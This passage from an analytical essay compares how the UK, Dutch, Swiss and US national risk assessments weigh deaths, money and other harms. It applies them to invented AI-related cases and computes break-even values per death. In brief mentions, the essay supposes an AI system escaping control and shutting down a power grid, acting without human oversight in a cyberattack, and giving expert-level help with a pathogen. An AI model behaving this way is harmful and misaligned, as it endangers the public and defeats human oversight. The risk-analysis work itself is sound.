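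This rule needs no explicit weights, but the government still weighs deaths against money when it sets the limits of each level. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a "moderate" impact means up to 200 deaths, 400 casualties or a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. If that level ends just below £1 billion, its upper limit equates one death with about £5 million. Panels from industry, charities and universities challenge the government's estimates, but the guide's account of the method doesn't mention testing how different limits would change the scores.

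The likelihood scores also need careful comparison because officials estimate the chance of a deliberate attack over two years and of other events over five. A 4% chance gets the same likelihood score in both cases, although the attack is two and a half times as likely in any given year.

The government classes AI as a *chronic risk*, a continuous challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. It assesses chronic risks by a separate method, so AI has no impact score of its own and no place on the grid. Officials must instead show how AI worsens sudden events such as cyberattacks. The 2026 edition adds a risk about interference in democracy.

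In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition of the register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the government keeps all risks under review and that it already referred to AI as a chronic risk in the register (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). That category suits a slow loss of jobs or trust, but an AI system that escaped control and shut down a power grid would be a sudden emergency.

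### The Netherlands: 18 criteria

The Dutch method comes from the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, a network of research institutes and intelligence agencies that works for the national security coordinator. Its guideline, *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), divides national security into six interests and measures damage to them with 18 criteria. Analysts rate a scenario from A (limited) to E (catastrophic) on each criterion that applies.

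For example, suppose a flood makes 500 square kilometres unusable for three weeks. Under the criterion for lost territory, analysts look up the area and duration in a table, which gives class B. They then raise the class to C if the area has more than 1,000 people per square kilometre, or lower it to A if it has fewer than 250.

Another criterion covers unwanted access to computer networks, regardless of what the intruder does with it. Analysts score any lost services, costs or public fear under other criteria, which helps them avoid counting the same damage twice. An AI system that broke into a power company and then did nothing could therefore get a score here without causing any deaths or financial losses. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, lists all 18 criteria in English. None of them mentions AI, but they include damage to the democratic constitutional system, so the Epistemic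 case would have a place.

To combine such scores into one number, an analyst can use *multi-criteria weighting*:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is the score on one criterion, each w is that criterion's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Early Dutch assessments used ten criteria and started with equal weights, although people differ in how much they care about each kind of harm.

The effect of equal weights also depends on how finely the criteria are divided. The current list has five criteria for the international order and one for nature. If all 18 criteria had the same weight, the international order would get 28% of the total and nature 6%. If the six interests had equal weight instead, each of these two would get 17%.

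This invented example shows how an analyst can test the weights. A flood is class D for deaths and for costs but doesn't affect democracy. An interference campaign is class E for damage to democracy and has no score for deaths or costs. If classes A to E count as 1 to 5 points and all three criteria have equal weight, the flood scores 2.7 and the campaign 1.7. The campaign overtakes the flood only if democracy gets more than about 44% of the weight.

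That result depends on treating the steps between classes as equal. If each class counts ten times as much as the one below it, the campaign overtakes the flood once democracy gets more than 9% of the weight. The conversion from letters to numbers can matter as much as the weights, so both need testing.

### Switzerland: everything in francs

Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection (FOCP) asks groups of experts to estimate the damage from each disaster on 12 indicators. It then multiplies each amount by a price and adds up the results. FOCP's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026) includes these prices:

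| Harm | Unit | Price in Swiss francs |
|---|---|---|
| Death | One person | 7.4 million |
| Life-threatening injury or illness | One person | 500,000 |
| Need for evacuation, shelter or care | One person for one day | 250 |
| Loss of an essential supply, such as drinking water | One person for one day | 500 |
| Damaged ecosystem | One square kilometre for one year | 330,000 |
| Lost assets or output | One franc | 1 |

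The price of a death is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which was 6.2 million francs in the previous edition and has since risen. The increase makes a large difference to the estimated cost of some disasters. In the pandemic scenario in BABS's *Bericht zur nationalen Risikoanalyse* (2026), the office's German-language risk report, a first wave infects 25% of the population and kills 0.4% of those infected. In a country of 9 million people, that means 9,000 deaths, which cost 56 billion francs at the old price and 67 billion at the new one. The headline of save.ch's *Civil protection* names pandemics and power shortages as the country's biggest risks.

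Other prices have less support. A day without electricity counts for a tenth as much as a day without drinking water. If 2 million people lose power for two days, the disruption is priced at 200 million francs, but it would be 2 billion if electricity were in the same group as water. FOCP acknowledges that "there is no scientific basis for the weighting" and says it developed these factors while using the method.

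Four indicators, including loss of public confidence in government, have no natural unit. Experts choose a class from a written description, and FOCP assigns it the average value of the matching class of financial damage. A severe loss of confidence that lasts several months is valued at 27 billion francs. A lasting or even irreversible loss is valued at 87 billion, about as much as 11,800 deaths. A permanent loss therefore counts only about three times as much as one that lasts several months, and 87 billion is the maximum, however many generations the loss affects.

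FOCP warns that the prices "may have a crucial effect" on the total and need regular checking. The sensitivity analyses in the previous edition, FOCP (2020), compared experts' estimates with models of past events for windstorms, floods and road accidents involving dangerous goods. The two agreed well, but this comparison tests only the damage estimates and doesn't show whether different prices would change the order of the disasters.

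The risk report lists 14 technological hazards, from plane crashes to mobile network failures, but AI isn't one of them. Cyberattacks appear separately, under hazards to society. An AI-assisted attack would therefore count only through the damage it did.

### The United States: no total

The US Department of Homeland Security's 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment reported deaths, injuries, economic losses and other effects separately instead of combining them into one total. This approach avoids the need to choose and test weights, but readers who want to rank priorities have to supply their own.

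The assessment predates today's AI models, but Stix and colleagues take their $1.4 billion threshold for national-level events from it. Their minor category covers events that cause "some harm or inconvenience" but stay below that threshold. At the $50,000 per death they use for a very deadly pandemic, an incident that killed 5,000 people and did no other damage would count as $250 million, well within the minor category. It would have to kill 28,000 people to reach the threshold. Keeping deaths in a separate column would prevent such a deadly incident from being classed as minor.

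### The four cases under eight measures

The table below ranks the invented cases by measures from the earlier sections. It relies on these assumptions:

- Each event has already happened, and deaths or costs that nobody recorded count as zero.
- The Cyber and Bio costs all fall in the first year, and output then returns to its counterfactual path.
- The Economic gap is 1% of $30 trillion in each of five years, without growth or discounting, and then closes.
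- Each death counts as $10 million where deaths are converted into money, a round figure within the official US range.
- In the Cyber case, an AI model acted without human oversight and over $1 billion of the loss was property. In the Bio case, a model gave expert-level help with the pathogen.
- The last row counts only outcomes that are irreversible for the country. Every death is irreversible for the person who dies, but the first row already counts those.

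The two most important totals are $420 billion for the outbreak ($20 billion + 40,000 × $10 million) and $1.5 trillion for the output gap (5 × $300 billion).

| Measure | Cyber | Bio | Economic | Epistemic | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | 40,000 | 0 | 0 | Bio, Cyber, then a tie |
| First-year dollars | $60 billion | $20 billion | $300 billion | $0 | Economic, Cyber, Bio, Epistemic |
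| Cumulative dollars | $60 billion | $20 billion | $1.5 trillion | $0 | Economic, Cyber, Bio, Epistemic |
| Cumulative dollars with $10 million per death | $60.2 billion | $420 billion | $1.5 trillion | $0 | Economic, Bio, Cyber, Epistemic |
| California's SB 53 | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Cyber and Bio above the others |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Too small | Counts | Large enough, but may be too slow | Doesn't count | Bio, perhaps with Economic, above the others |
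| Delphi scale (1–5) | Between 4 and 5 | Between 4 and 5 | 5 | 4 if elections end, otherwise perhaps 2 | Economic, then Cyber and Bio tied, then Epistemic |
| Chance of an irreversible outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | Epistemic, then a tie |

Bio, Economic and Epistemic each come first on at least one measure, and Cyber shares first place under California's law. Someone who wanted to rank a particular harm first could find a respectable measure that did so.

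Some comparisons are much harder to reverse than others. Economic is more severe than Cyber on every measure in dollars, and because Cyber killed only 20 people, a death would have to count for $72 billion to reverse that order. Cyber and Bio change places once a death counts for about $1 million. The order is the same in the first-year and cumulative rows, but Economic is five times as severe as Cyber in the first year and 25 times as severe cumulatively, which matters to anyone dividing a budget in proportion to the losses.

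The zeros for Epistemic reflect a lack of measurement. They would be a poor reason to put it last.

### Break-even values

A *break-even value* is the value of an assumption at which two harms are equally severe. For Bio and Economic, it is the value per death, v, that solves

$20 billion + 40,000v = $1.5 trillion

so v = $1.48 trillion ÷ 40,000 = $37 million.

This and the $1 million at which Bio overtakes Cyber give three possible orders. The last column lists values from earlier sections.

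| Value per death | Order | Values in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1 million | Economic, Cyber, Bio | $50,000 in the pandemic estimate by Stix and colleagues, $100,000 at the top Delphi level |
| $1 million to $37 million | Economic, Bio, Cyber | $14.1 million used by the US health department, $20 million implied by California's law |
| Over $37 million | Bio, Economic, Cyber | $100 million implied by the lowest figures in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |

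Showing how the order changes with the value placed on a death tells a reader more than a single ranking would. Two people who value a death at $5 million and $20 million can see that they agree on the order and don't need to settle their difference. Someone who prefers $50 million can see why they disagree with both. A single ranking that used $10 million would give the first two people the right order without showing them how far the value could move before the order changed, and it would give the third person the wrong order.

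Break-even values also show which other assumptions deserve attention. The $37 million depends on counting all five years of the slump. A planner who looks only one or two years ahead gets a different result:

| Years of the slump counted | Output gap | Value per death at which Bio overtakes Economic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 billion | $7 million |
| 2 | $600 billion | $14.5 million |
| 3 | $900 billion | $22 million |
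| 5 | $1.5 trillion | $37 million |

Over one year, Bio is worse if each death is valued at $10 million. Over two years, the break-even value per death is almost exactly the US health department's central value. Discounting matters far less than the time horizon. A rate of 3% a year, with the first year counted in full, shrinks the five-year gap to about $1.4 trillion and lowers the break-even value only to $35 million.

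The order also depends on the death tolls. At $10 million per death, the outbreak would have to kill 148,000 people to be as severe as the output gap. If the slump also caused 10,000 unrecorded deaths, the break-even value per death would rise from $37 million to $49 million, because the difference between the two death tolls would be smaller.

Changing one assumption at a time can make an order look more stable than it is. The break-even falls to $22 million if the slump lasts three years instead of five, and to about $25 million if the outbreak kills 60,000 people instead of 40,000. Both figures are above the US health department's range. Together, the two changes lower the break-even to under $15 million, well inside that range. Analysts should also test combinations of plausible changes.

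The Epistemic case can be compared in the same way, by asking how bad it would be to lose competitive elections permanently. A 1 in 1,000 chance of that loss has an expected cost of one-thousandth of the loss. With each death valued at $10 million, the Epistemic case ranks above Cyber if the loss is as bad as losing about two years of national output, above Bio at 14 years, and above Economic at 50. Few people have a dollar value for elections in mind, but many could say whether they would give up two or 50 years of national output to keep them.

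### One total or several columns

The main argument for a common unit is that governments make these trade-offs anyway, since every safety budget implies a price for preventing a death. FOCP says it needs to compare risks because resources are limited and the hazards are so varied. It at least states its prices, so a critic can object to 7.4 million francs per death or to the low weight on electricity. In Britain a critic would first have to work out the price from the limits of each level. A total in money also includes the lesser harms that a score based only on the most severe consequence leaves out.

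The argument for several units is that the weights needed to combine them are political choices. Economists can study what people pay for a safer car, but no study can establish that an irreversible loss of confidence in government is as bad as losing 11,800 lives. Officials have to choose some number to calculate a single total, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell that the number wasn't well measured.

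A single figure can also hide disagreement. Suppose two ministers are responsible for a decision, one values a death at $5 million and the other at $50 million, and their officials use the average, $27.5 million. The outbreak then comes to $1.12 trillion and ranks below the $1.5 trillion output gap. The second minister would have put it at $2.02 trillion and ranked it first. The officials would report a ranking that the second minister rejects, based on a value that neither minister holds.

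Separate columns avoid this, but they leave the reader with the hardest step, which is weighing the columns against each other. A reader choosing between eight rows may pick the one that supports what they already wanted to do, and it's harder to hold them to account for weights they never stated. A long list of columns can also bias the result unintentionally, as the five Dutch criteria for the international order would if a reader counted high scores.

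There are good arguments for making both trade-offs and disagreement visible, and an assessment can do both by publishing the separate estimates, the prices, the total and the break-even values. The Swiss method already comes close, because FOCP publishes a profile of all 12 indicators alongside the total. But the profile gives only a class for each indicator. In the class for 3,000 to 10,000 deaths, the deaths could be valued at 22 billion to 74 billion francs, so a reader who prefers a different price per death can't recalculate the total with any precision. Publishing the estimated number of deaths would solve that problem if it came with an uncertainty range.
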